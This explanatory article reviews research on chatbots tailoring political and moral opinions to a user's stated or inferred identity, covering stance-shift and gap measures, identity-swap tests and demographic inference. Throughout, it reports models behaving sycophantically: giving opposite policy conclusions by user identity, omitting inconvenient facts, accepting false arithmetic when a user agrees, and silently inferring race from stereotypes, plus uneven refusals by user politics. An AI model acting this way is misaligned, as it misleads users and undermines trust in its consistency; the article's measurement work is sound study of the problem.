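# Tailoring political and moral opinions to a user's perceived identity

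## What does it mean for a chatbot to tailor its opinions?

A chatbot tailors its opinions when it changes the substance of its answer to a contested question to match the identity or views of the person asking. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy, in the same words except that one begins "I am a progressive Democrat" and the other "I am a conservative Republican". It tells the first that the increase is a good idea on balance, because a higher top rate would be fair and would pay for schools and health care. It tells the second that the increase is a mistake on balance, because higher rates discourage investment and drive capital abroad. Both answers could be free of false statements. The problem is that the chatbot recommended opposite policies based only on who seemed to be asking.

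A chatbot can adapt to a user without tailoring its opinions. It might give a farmer an example from farming, for instance, while keeping the same arguments and conclusion. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction, saying that a model may mirror the user's tone but that the slant of a prompt should not change its reasoning, its facts or its coverage of the issue. Some changes of substance may also be legitimate, such as when a user asks which policy best fits their own values.

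### Stances without beliefs

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that calculate what text is likely to follow a given text. The program writes a reply by repeating that calculation, adding a small piece each time. The text it starts from includes the user's question, the rest of the conversation and often a stored profile of the user. If a user says "I am a conservative Republican" before asking about taxes, that remark is part of the text used to calculate the reply, so it can change the answer.

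*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers train such a model. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it on curated examples of instructions and good responses. In the last stage, preference training, people choose between responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer, sometimes using a second model that has learned to predict the ratings. Researchers have usually blamed this stage for sycophancy, reasoning that people like agreement, but Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was already present before it began.

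Opinion tailoring is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or consistency. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, note that the word implies a motive and trace it to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who made false accusations for personal gain. This makes the term slightly unfortunate, because researchers observe a pattern in a model's outputs and don't need to assume a motive. The pattern can also occur without open agreement. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish agreement sycophancy, meaning overly affirming or flattering responses, from perspective sycophancy, meaning responses that excessively mirror the user's viewpoint. For example, a model can describe a news story through a conservative lens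 for a conservative reader without endorsing anything. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when mirroring becomes "excessive" is a normative question, which is a good reason to measure how a model's responses shift before separately judging whether the shift is excessive.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's opinions by its behaviour. When asked political questions repeatedly, a model gives answers that form a fairly stable pattern, which researchers can place on the same scale as politicians' positions. Political scientists already infer legislators' ideology from roll-call votes in a similar way. In this sense, a model has an opinion on wealth taxes if it reliably takes one side when asked. It is unsettled whether anything like belief lies behind the pattern. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior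 in Language Models*, found it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, but they tested only whether an inferred degree of belief helps an observer predict further outputs. Researchers can measure tailoring without settling whether models have beliefs.

The behavioural definition is limited because the stance a model expresses when asked directly may not affect what it does elsewhere. *Think Again!* (2025) gives the example of a model that states a pro-life position but may not reflect it in its advice to a user.

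### Baseline, shift and gap

To measure tailoring one needs a number for stance, that is, for the side an answer favours and how strongly. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had three language models act as judges, scoring each answer from -10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and took the mean. The baseline is the stance a model takes when the prompt says nothing about the user. Then:

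stance shift = stance with the cue − baseline

If a model's answer on taxes scores -1 at baseline and +4 once the user claims to be a conservative, the shift is +5. A second quantity compares two opposed users directly:

gap = stance given to the right-wing user − stance given to the left-wing user

A positive gap means the answers move in the same direction as the users' politics, and a negative gap means they move in the opposite direction. The gap is also the difference between the two shifts from the baseline. If R and L are the two stances and B is the baseline, then (R − B) − (L − B) = R − L, so the baseline cancels.

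A model's baseline answers, given when the prompt says nothing about the user, may already be tailored. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the same survey questions with and without an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". On 30 of the most partisan questions, they also asked each model which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time when the prompt contained no information about that person, compared with 87% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Asked to describe the unidentified person, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that such reports may not reflect the computation that produces the answers. Still, the models evidently did not treat an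 unidentified user as neutral, so a left-leaning baseline may include some tailoring. Measuring the gap between the answers given to two users avoids this problem, but it does not show for which user the model changed its answers more.

Three imaginary models make the distinctions plain. Suppose that each has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users.

| Model | Answer to left-wing users | Answer to right-wing users | Average | Gap |
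|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -3 | -3 | -3 | 0 |
| B | -5 | +5 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A has a fixed lean. Right-wing users may reasonably object to it, but every user gets the same answer. Model C is balanced. Its answer on taxes might resemble a sample in the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, which sets revenue and fairness against lost investment and capital flight without choosing a side. Model B tailors its answers to the user. An audit that averaged answers across users could not distinguish B from C and would rate B as less biased than A, even though B is the only one of the three that gives opposite answers to the same question.

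An audit that gave the models no information about the user would do no better, because the table does not specify B's baseline. If B's baseline is 0, B looks the same as C in the audit. If it is -3, B looks the same as A, and its two shifts are -2 and +8 instead of -5 and +5. The gap between B's answers to the two users is 10 either way. So it makes sense that Törnberg and Schimmel describe political bias as a response profile to be mapped across different users. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call movement towards the user's politics "ideological mimicry". They also want audits to report both where a model stands and how its stance moves.

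Some real chatbots show a smaller version of Model B's gap. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored answers on a five-point scale and found that answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.68 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. These gaps are around a sixth of the distance between the ends of the scale, compared with half for Model B.

Averaging across topics can mislead, as averaging across users can. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' overall positions looked moderate because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. Every user might receive the same mixture, so this does not show tailoring. But averaging can also hide tailoring, since a model that moved towards its users' views on taxes and away from them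 on gun control could show an average gap of zero.

The gap also lets us establish that a model tailors its opinions without first deciding what a neutral answer would be, which is perhaps its most important advantage. Calling Model A biased requires defending the claim that 0 is neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it presupposes a neutral point that nobody has adequately defined, and the AI developer Anthropic concedes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of political bias. If we move the zero point three places to the left, A becomes the balanced model and C leans right, but B's gap is still 10.

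A small gap is also different from even-handedness, the standard Anthropic prefers. Under that standard, a model should give opposing political requests help of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Model B could meet it if its left-wing and right-wing answers were equally thorough.

### Identity cues and stated opinions

The examples so far use an explicit identity cue, a direct statement of who the user is. An implicit identity cue is something from which identity can be guessed, such as a name, a dialect, a writing style or an earlier conversation. The same cue can be explicit about one part of identity and implicit about another. A user who mentions being a 70-year-old man is explicit about his age and sex, but hints at his politics only to the extent that age and sex correlate with political views. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied race, gender, age and education alongside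 stated ideology, and stated ideology influenced the answers most in every model they analysed.

A stated opinion, unlike an identity, is a view on the question itself, such as "I think taxes on the rich are already too high". Fu and colleagues built their experiment around this difference. One of their items is a short news report in which stricter air-quality rules have raised investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. The baseline prompt contained only the report. Another version added a profile of the user as a member of a political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", a label from the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters. Another added a first-person argument for one side, with identity markers removed, and the last added both the profile and an argument.

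The distinction between stated opinions and identity labels matters because a model can simply echo a stated opinion, but with only an identity label it has to fill in a position from a stereotype of what people with that label think. Fu and colleagues found that sensitivity to one does not predict sensitivity to the other. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had a gap of 15.8 points in response to identity labels but -5.2 in response to stated opinions, meaning that it moved away from the view the user had expressed. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B responded more to stated opinions, with a gap of 10.3 points compared with 4.6 for identity labels. Thirteen models are too few for a firm ranking, but a test that used only stated opinions would have classed Kimi K2.5 as resistant to tailoring.

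Batzner and colleagues note that researchers use both "I am" and "You are" descriptions to test for sycophancy, and that such tests may confuse sycophancy with personalization. A user who writes "You are a conservative commentator" is asking the chatbot to play a role, so a conservative answer follows the user's instructions. That prompt is not a cue to the user's own identity, unlike "I am a conservative", which describes the user without asking for a conservative answer.

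### Questions without an answer key

Many tests of sycophancy depend on there being a correct answer. If a model solves a sum and then abandons the solution because the user objects, one conversation is enough to show the fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring sycophancy requires ground truth about the user's claim, because agreeing with a correct claim is helpful. But the paper's own scheme does not force moral claims to be true or false. It has one label for claims on which evidence or experts divide and another for claims that rest on faith or values.

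The Model Spec makes a similar division. A model should give the best-supported answer when asked whether the Earth is flat. When asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give context and a range of views, generally without taking a stance, though OpenAI makes an exception for questions about fundamental human rights violations such as slavery. A question like the tax increase has no answer key, so a grader could not mark either "yes, raise them" or "no" as wrong.

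Comparing two answers can, however, reveal a fault even without an answer key. In another example from the Model Spec, a model grades a proof of the Pythagorean theorem at 5 out of 5 when the student's name is Mike, and at 4.5 when the same proof comes from Maria. Geometry has an answer key, but a reader who knew no geometry could still see that something had gone wrong, since only the name had changed. In an identity-swap test like this one, an evaluator asks the same question with only the identity cue changed and compares the answers. The test is a useful addition where an answer key exists, but evaluators have to rely mainly on it for contested questions, which have no key.

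In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) shows the value of comparing a model's answers to opposing users, using stated opinions in place of identities. Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and older model, that cats are better than dogs and, in separate trials, that dogs are better than cats. The model tended to agree with both claims. It had a stable preference for books over films, agreeing 90% of the time that books are better and rejecting the reverse claim at a comparable rate. The 90% figure alone would have looked like the same tendency to agree with the user. The prompt asked the model to play a friend in casual conversation, which may well have encouraged agreement, but the method does not depend on that detail.

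A swap test shows that two answers are inconsistent, but unlike an answer key, it doesn't show which of them, if either, the model should have given. It also has to allow for chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put their differently worded questions to each model five times and found more variation in free text than in multiple-choice answers. A gap between answers is evidence of tailoring only when it is larger than the variation expected from repeating the same prompt.

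Users are badly placed to notice this tailoring. Each of the two people asking about taxes sees only one answer, which reads reasonably, and somebody would have to compare both answers to find the tailoring. It can also be harder to detect in the text when the model responds to an identity label rather than a stated opinion. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the judges flagged 18% of baseline answers for ignoring trade-offs and treating one position as the only defensible one. That share rose to 38% when the user had stated an opinion and to 30% when the model had only the identity label.

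## How far do answers move when users state their politics?

Perez, Ringer and colleagues reported an early test of tailoring in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They put an invented biography of the user before multiple-choice questions that had no correct answer, then counted how often a model chose the answer that suited the person described. The questions came from a quiz that sorts people into political types and from surveys on philosophy and on natural language processing. According to the summary in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's internal models matched the user more often as they grew larger, and training on human preferences did not reduce the matching and sometimes increased it.

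Wei and colleagues then put the same kinds of question to Google's PaLM models, using 1,000 examples from each set. When they removed the user's views from the prompt, the models did not favor the answers that would have matched, so any matching above chance came from the biography. Matching rose by 19.8% between the model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, the training on example responses that comes before preference training, raised matching by an average of 26.0% in the smallest model. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions.

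They also tested the models on incorrect sums. In one prompt, a user named John Doe introduced himself as a professor of mathematics and agreed that 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of the instruction-tuned models rejected such claims nearly every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. So the lack of a correct answer can't fully explain why models tailor their answers to political questions. Further training on claims that were true or false regardless of the user's opinion made the models between 4.7% and 10.0% less likely to match the user on questions without correct answers, though the training included no such questions.

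Two studies have not confirmed the link with model size. Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, tested 21 models and found that size explained only about 4% of the variation in how far their answers moved, a relation too weak to distinguish from chance. Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, in *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, could not confirm the link either. Wei and colleagues compared sizes within one family of models, while Soares and colleagues compared models from different developers, whose training also differs, so these results don't quite contradict the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues also noted that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests, but commercial models do adapt to the user's politics in the more recent experiments described below.

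### Who the user is and what the user thinks

John Doe gave the model a credential and an opinion at once, so his example does not show which one influenced the model's answer. Fu and colleagues separated the two with the four prompt versions described earlier. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 450 policy dilemmas, 15 on each of 30 subjects within economics, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each dilemma came with a left-leaning and a right-leaning response, and American crowd workers agreed with the intended labels on 93.5% of them. GPT-4.1 then turned each dilemma into a short news report with evidence for both sides. The researchers asked thirteen models for an opinion on the news in at most 200 words and told them not to mention the user's social group. The news report was the same in all four versions, so a change in the answer had to come from the added text.

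Every model's answers moved towards the politics of the group in the user's profile. Mistral Small 3.2's answers moved 4.0 points on the 20-point scale between the groups that shifted them furthest left and furthest right, about a quarter as far as Kimi K2.5's.

Fu and colleagues then ranked the models by their gap for identities and by their gap for stated opinions, and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when they are exactly reversed. The correlation was -0.76, meaning that the models that moved furthest for an identity tended to move least for an opinion. Mistral Small, for example, had the smallest gap for identities but one of the larger gaps for opinions, at 8.3 points. Fu and colleagues do not establish why the two gaps should trade off.

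One possible explanation is where the text appeared. The identity was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, while the opinion was in the user's own message. A model that gives more weight to system prompts might look more sensitive to identity. Fu and colleagues moved the identity into the user's message for one model and the opinion into the system prompt for another, using 30 items each, and both effects remained. This shows that each cue works in either place, but not that the ranking of all thirteen models would stay the same.

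The identity condition also gave the model more than a label. The profile of Faith and Flag Conservatives is a paragraph that mentions strong support for Donald Trump, restrictive views on abortion and a preference for military strength over diplomacy. Military spending was one of the subjects in the dilemmas, so on some items the profile nearly stated the user's view. The prompt introduced the profile as the background of the person for whom the model was writing, which could reasonably imply that the model should use it. The large gaps therefore measure the response to a detailed political profile, and a single word might well produce smaller ones.

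### When identity and opinion meet

Fu and colleagues found that when a user's profile and argument lean the same way politically, together they move a model's answers less than the sum of their separate effects. This held in every model. The average combined shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate ones.

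Part of this shortfall arises because the sums add the sizes of the shifts and ignore their direction. A conservative profile combined with a left-wing argument would therefore fall short even if each had its full effect. But the combined shift was still smaller than the sum of the separate shifts when the profile and the argument agreed. The scale may contribute to this, since it stops at 10 and an answer that is already strongly right-wing has little room to move further.

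Cases where a user's profile and argument conflict matter more for users. When a user with the profile of a Committed Conservative argued for the left-wing side, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right of its baseline and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved 6.8. A conservative who defends stricter air-quality rules could therefore receive a more right-wing answer than an anonymous user would. This is hard to describe as pleasing the user, who has just argued the opposite. The answer follows the group's usual views even though the user has given better evidence of their own. Fu and colleagues present these results as examples of what some models do and do not claim that identity generally outweighs the user's argument.

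A more extreme label also does not always produce a larger shift. Faith and Flag Conservatives are to the right of Committed Conservatives in the typology, but six of the thirteen models moved less far right for them, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash moved only about 1 point. Fu and colleagues read the answers and found that the affected models tended to switch to a detached style, remarking that a text was aimed at this group instead of adopting the group's view.

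The judges also flagged answers that left out one side's facts or arguments. They flagged 9% of answers at baseline, 28% with only a stated opinion, 20% with only the profile and 39% with both. An answer can therefore move towards the user's group while still presenting facts from both sides, which is one reason identity-driven shifts are harder to notice. However, flags also became more common as shifts grew, so comparing answers with shifts of similar size would show more clearly whether identity-driven shifts involve fewer omissions.

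All these scores come from language models acting as judges, two of which were also among the thirteen models tested. The judges ranked the baseline answers almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.91 between each pair. They agreed less about the shifts, with correlations of at least 0.62 for those caused by identity alone and as low as 0.38 for those caused by identity and opinion together. Three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory rated 100 answers from the identity-and-opinion cases, and their average ratings correlated at 0.63 with the judges' scores. The results are probably reliable about the direction of the shifts, but not about their exact sizes in the conflicting cases.

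Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona. The personas changed the models' baseline answers but had almost no effect on how far those answers shifted when users stated their politics. Whether a model had a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shifts. A developer who instructs a model to be a centrist may therefore get more centrist baseline answers but about the same amount of tailoring.

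### One word in a biography

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used a much shorter cue. A typical biography described a Black man in his 40s with a secondary education, who was liberal in one version and conservative in another. They combined such details to produce 2,700 biographies and placed each one before questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The questions covered ten subjects, including immigration, climate policy and the war in Ukraine, though some subjects applied to only one or two of the countries.

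All eight models with enough usable answers moved towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale in open-weight models, which anyone can download, and was smaller in the two closed commercial models. Across all eight, the gap was about 15% to 37% of the distance between the ends of the scale. The equivalent figures for Fu and colleagues are 20% to 79%, but these should be larger because they compare the two most effective of nine detailed profiles. The two studies also tested different models. Neither range is a reliable estimate of how much chatbots in general tailor their opinions.

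In the same experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested two subtler signals. In one treatment, they kept the question but changed its contested terms, replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", or "the Ukrainian government" with "the Kiev regime". In another, they built an assumption into the question, for example that immigration depresses wages. The table compares the resulting gaps for the eight models, in points on the five-point scale.

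| Model | Stated ideology (multiple choice) | Contested terms (multiple choice) | Built-in assumptions (free text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.48 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.15 | 1.55 | 1.69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.82 |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 1.01 | 2.21 |
| Command A | 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 0.68 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
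| Claude Haiku 5.5 (closed) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 1.18 |

(The first figure for Mistral Large adds two coefficients from a statistical model that controls for subject and country.)

Among the open-weight models, Qwen had the largest gap for stated ideology and the smallest for contested terms. Its gap for built-in assumptions was the smallest of those models in free text but the largest of any model in multiple choice. As with identities and opinions, a model's response to one political signal is a poor guide to its response to another, and the response also depends on the answer format.

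The gaps for questions with built-in assumptions need the most caution. A model asked "How does immigration depress wages?" may simply explain how it could, and a judge will probably score the explanation as opposed to immigration. Failing to challenge the question is not quite the same as changing stance. In multiple choice, the opposing items were separate claims, so a model could agree with both. Open-weight models did so in about a fifth of subject-country combinations on average.

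Contested terms give a cleaner comparison because the two versions differ only in a few words. Open-weight models gave answers on opposite sides of the neutral point in 16.9% of the matched pairs, and closed models did so in 4.2%. The open-weight rate was 24.0% in multiple choice and 9.8% in free text, though the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge scored the answers. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

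Random variation cannot easily explain the reversals in free text. Chance would move answers against the wording about as often as with it, but no judge found reversals against the wording in more than 1.0% of pairs. But some of the movement may be defensible. The phrase "Russia's unprovoked invasion" contains a claim that "Russia's special military operation" does not, and a model that accepts the claim has a reason to answer differently. The word "conservative" in a biography gives the model no such reason, because a user's politics are not evidence of whether a policy is good.

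There is little sign that the problem is disappearing as models improve. Only Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, both with 27 billion parameters, allowed a fair comparison between generations. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives grew from about 1.11 points in Gemma 2 to 1.47 in Gemma 3, but one pair of models is too few to establish a trend.

### Missing answers

Closed models often did not give a rating when the prompt contained a biography, which makes their gaps harder to trust. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts, including 72% of those about abortion. Its refusal rate was 25.5% for conservatives, 16.2% for liberals and 11.9% for users with no stated leaning. The remaining answers could understate the gap if the questions it refused for conservatives were the ones on which it would have moved furthest, but they could equally overstate it.

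Macmillan-Scott and colleagues resubmitted each failed prompt up to five times. When they then compared only cases where Haiku had answered the same question for otherwise identical liberal and conservative users, the gap fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.58 points. Counting every missing answer as neutral gave a gap of 0.55. Filling in the missing answers in the most extreme ways possible gave gaps from -0.05 to 1.15. Haiku very probably does tailor its answers, but ruling out a gap of zero requires an assumption about the missing ones. GPT-6 Luna answered nearly everything, so its worst-case estimate was indistinguishable from the original.

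Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of the comparison of biographies because only 59% of its replies were usable, even after repeated attempts. Most of the rest gave an overview of the issue without a rating. The experiment requires a rating, so it treats these replies as missing data, even though an overview of both sides is arguably what a user asking about a contested question should receive.

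### Brazil and Germany

The results so far come from English-speaking countries. Soares and colleagues worked in Portuguese, with 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. Three language models all had to agree on which statement in each pair was left-wing and which was right-wing. The 21 tested models then rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The system prompt was either empty or said that the user identified with the left or the right. A model's position is its rating of the right-wing statement minus its rating of the left-wing one, averaged over all pairs, so it ranges from -4 to +4.

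Soares and colleagues summarise the movement in a "chameleon index":

chameleon index = |position for left-wing user − baseline| + |position for right-wing user − baseline|

A model that moves from -1 to -2 for a left-wing user and from -1 to +2 for a right-wing user has an index of 1 + 3 = 4. The index equals the gap between the two users' answers when the shifts go in opposite directions, as they do here. If the model moves in the same direction for both users, the index exceeds the gap. Two shifts of +1, for example, give an index of 2 but a gap of zero, because both users receive the same answer.

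All 21 models moved towards the user's side. Twenty leaned left at baseline, and the great majority of these crossed to the right when the user was right-wing. Most models also moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones, though the wording of the statements may explain this. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had some of the highest indices, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest.

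Llama's low chameleon index may reflect indiscriminate agreement rather than steady positions. It agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was, and since every pair contains opposing statements, it must often have agreed with both. A model that agrees equally with everything has a position of 0 in all three conditions, and so a perfect index of 0. Buchan's test with cats and dogs exposed the same weakness in an earlier Llama model.

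The size of the shift varied a good deal by topic. Models moved most on the economy and public security, and least on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice. Soares and colleagues suggest that safety training may constrain what models say about institutions. Another possible explanation is the choice of statements, since nearly all models agreed with nearly all the statements on corruption and justice, which left little room for a user's politics to change the answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

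*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) tests models against several German parties instead of two political sides. It uses 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, an official website that compares voters' answers with those of the parties. It scores how closely a model's answers agree with each party's, from 0 to 100, and repeats the test with prompts that introduce the user as a leading politician. When the prompt to ChatGPT-3.5 included "I am Friedrich Merz", his party and a few personal details, the model's agreement with his conservative CDU-CSU rose from 54.7 to 63.4.

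The largest increase, 11.3 points, was for Alice Weidel of the right-wing AfD. Bleick and colleagues likewise found that AfD personas had an especially strong influence on models' answers, although the AfD also started from the lowest score and had the most room to rise. Even so, the answers to "Weidel" agreed more with the two more moderate parties of the right than with her own, so the model's baseline leaning still limited how far its answers moved. ChatGPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so these figures are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current chatbots.

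Batzner and colleagues expected "You are Friedrich Merz" to have a much stronger effect than "I am Friedrich Merz", but the two prompts produced similar changes. They conclude that "personalization" describes the result better than "sycophancy", because a test like this can't show flattery or intent. The model may have treated both prompts as requests to answer as Merz would. Calling the behaviour personalization doesn't settle whether it did, but a free-text answer might, because a model playing Merz would write something different from one advising him.

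### What a single forced choice can show

Forced-choice tests are good at showing whether an answer moved and in which direction. The options are the same for every user, no judge has to interpret the reply, and researchers can easily repeat the question thousands of times. Experiments in several countries, with different models and cues, had consistent results, so it is very unlikely that one badly worded questionnaire produced the effect.

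They are much worse at showing what a user would have read. In *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, a news report from the foundation that funded the Brazilian research, La Banca (2026) writes that the models' responses omit facts that conflict with the user's view. The experiment could not have shown this, because the models replied only with phrases such as "agree" or "strongly disagree". Evidence about omitted facts comes from the free-text answers that Fu and colleagues collected.

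A model's multiple-choice rating may also differ from what it would write in free text. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the two formats for their seven main open-weight models, the scores fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases. They tested biographies only in multiple choice, so the gaps they found for stated ideology may not carry over to free text. Free text has its own weakness, because a person or a program has to score it.

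All these experiments also put the cue and the question into a single exchange. In ordinary use, a person may mention voting for a party long before asking about taxes, or the chatbot may have the information in a stored profile. Fu and colleagues think their figures are plausibly a lower bound, because a model can concede gradually over a conversation. But the figures could also overstate the effect, because a political label directly before a political question is about as prominent as a cue can be, and the same remark might matter less twenty messages earlier. Settling this would require tests with longer conversations.

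Finally, researchers usually test the models through a programming interface, without the instructions that a company adds to its public chatbot. Wei and colleagues suspected that such instructions might be one reason ChatGPT and Bard had seemed less sycophantic than the PaLM models. The gap in the public chatbot's answers may therefore be larger or smaller than the one researchers measure.

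## Do names, dialect and writing style change the answers?

Most people who ask a chatbot about taxes don't say which party they support, but they may still reveal something about themselves through implicit cues. Karadal and Kekulluoglu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, describe implicit personalization as a model deducing a user's background from such cues and changing its response to match. To tailor an opinion this way, the model has to infer the user's group and then give the answer it predicts that group would like. A model might recognise an older user and still give the answer it gives everyone, or it might have different answers for older users but rarely recognise one.

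### Inferring the group

Models can infer a person's politics from writing that isn't about politics. For *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected posts by 3,511 Debate.org users who identified as Republicans or Democrats, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which side each user was on. Given only posts on general subjects, GPT-4o scored 0.685 for the Debate.org users and 0.799 for the Reddit users, on a measure where random guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect guessing gives 1. Posts about religion were more revealing than posts about sports or fashion. A Reddit user's comments in a single forum were much less revealing than the same user's comments across several.

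These scores probably overstate what happens in an ordinary chat. Lee and colleagues explicitly asked for a guess, which a user asking about taxes would not do. The Reddit users were also well-liked partisans, whose politics may be easier to spot than most people's.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models infer a user's identity without being asked. They used templates to simulate users who asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and teasing from friends. In some conversations the user repeatedly mentioned things stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup for Asian users. They then applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's internal numbers. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of the conversations with Asian stereotypes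 and 7.4% of those with neutral items. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

The models rarely disclosed these inferences, naming the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when the simulated user asked directly, for example "What is my race?". But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests requested a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, so asking a chatbot what it has inferred is a poor way to find out. Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When the stereotypes in a conversation conflicted with the user's stated gender, the probe indicated that Llama had inferred the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

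Real conversations contain far fewer stereotypes, and models infer much less from them. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 nearly 7,500 real conversations and asked it to infer seven attributes of each user. Its guesses were more accurate than always naming the most common group for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency, and it never guessed that a user was 55 or older.

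Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several cues directly in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They gave models each kind of cue for a Black user, then asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the share of prompts for which the model answered "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
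| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (depending on the list of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

Models can encode a user's group without stating it, so some of the figures may be low because the models avoided naming a race. Even so, the difference between a label and every other cue is so large that experiments with labels are a poor guide to how often a model would identify the same users from their names or writing.

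### From the group to the answer

The best evidence that models adjust their answers to a group comes from explicit labels, such as the political profiles that Fu and colleagues used. But political labels are a special case because they indicate what a group's members think. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found only small and uneven effects of race, gender, age and education, even though the biographies they used stated these traits outright.

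Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal representation of the user influences what it writes. When stereotypes clashed with a user's stated identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) used the probe to push the model's internal state back towards the stated group, and its answers then mentioned that group more often. But when the user had stated no identity, pushing the model towards "no information" did not remove the stereotypes from its answers. The questions also asked for things like stories and recommendations, not opinions on contested issues.

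A model can also represent demographic groups accurately but barely use that information. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that parts of Mistral-7B arranged groups in a way that resembled the real differences between their survey answers. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of its prediction error. Robbani used the model to simulate survey respondents, so the result may not apply to a chatbot answering a user.

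A rough calculation shows how the two steps combine. If a cue affected answers only through the inferred group, then:

gap from the cue ≈ (difference in how often the model infers the group) × (gap from an explicit label)

Suppose a model takes 80% of right-wing users and 20% of left-wing users to be right-wing. A 1-point gap between labelled users would then shrink to 0.6 points between unlabelled ones, because the two rates differ by 0.6. For race, this difference is much smaller. Dialect led Llama to infer a Black user in 14.5% of cases, so at most about a seventh of the label's effect would remain.

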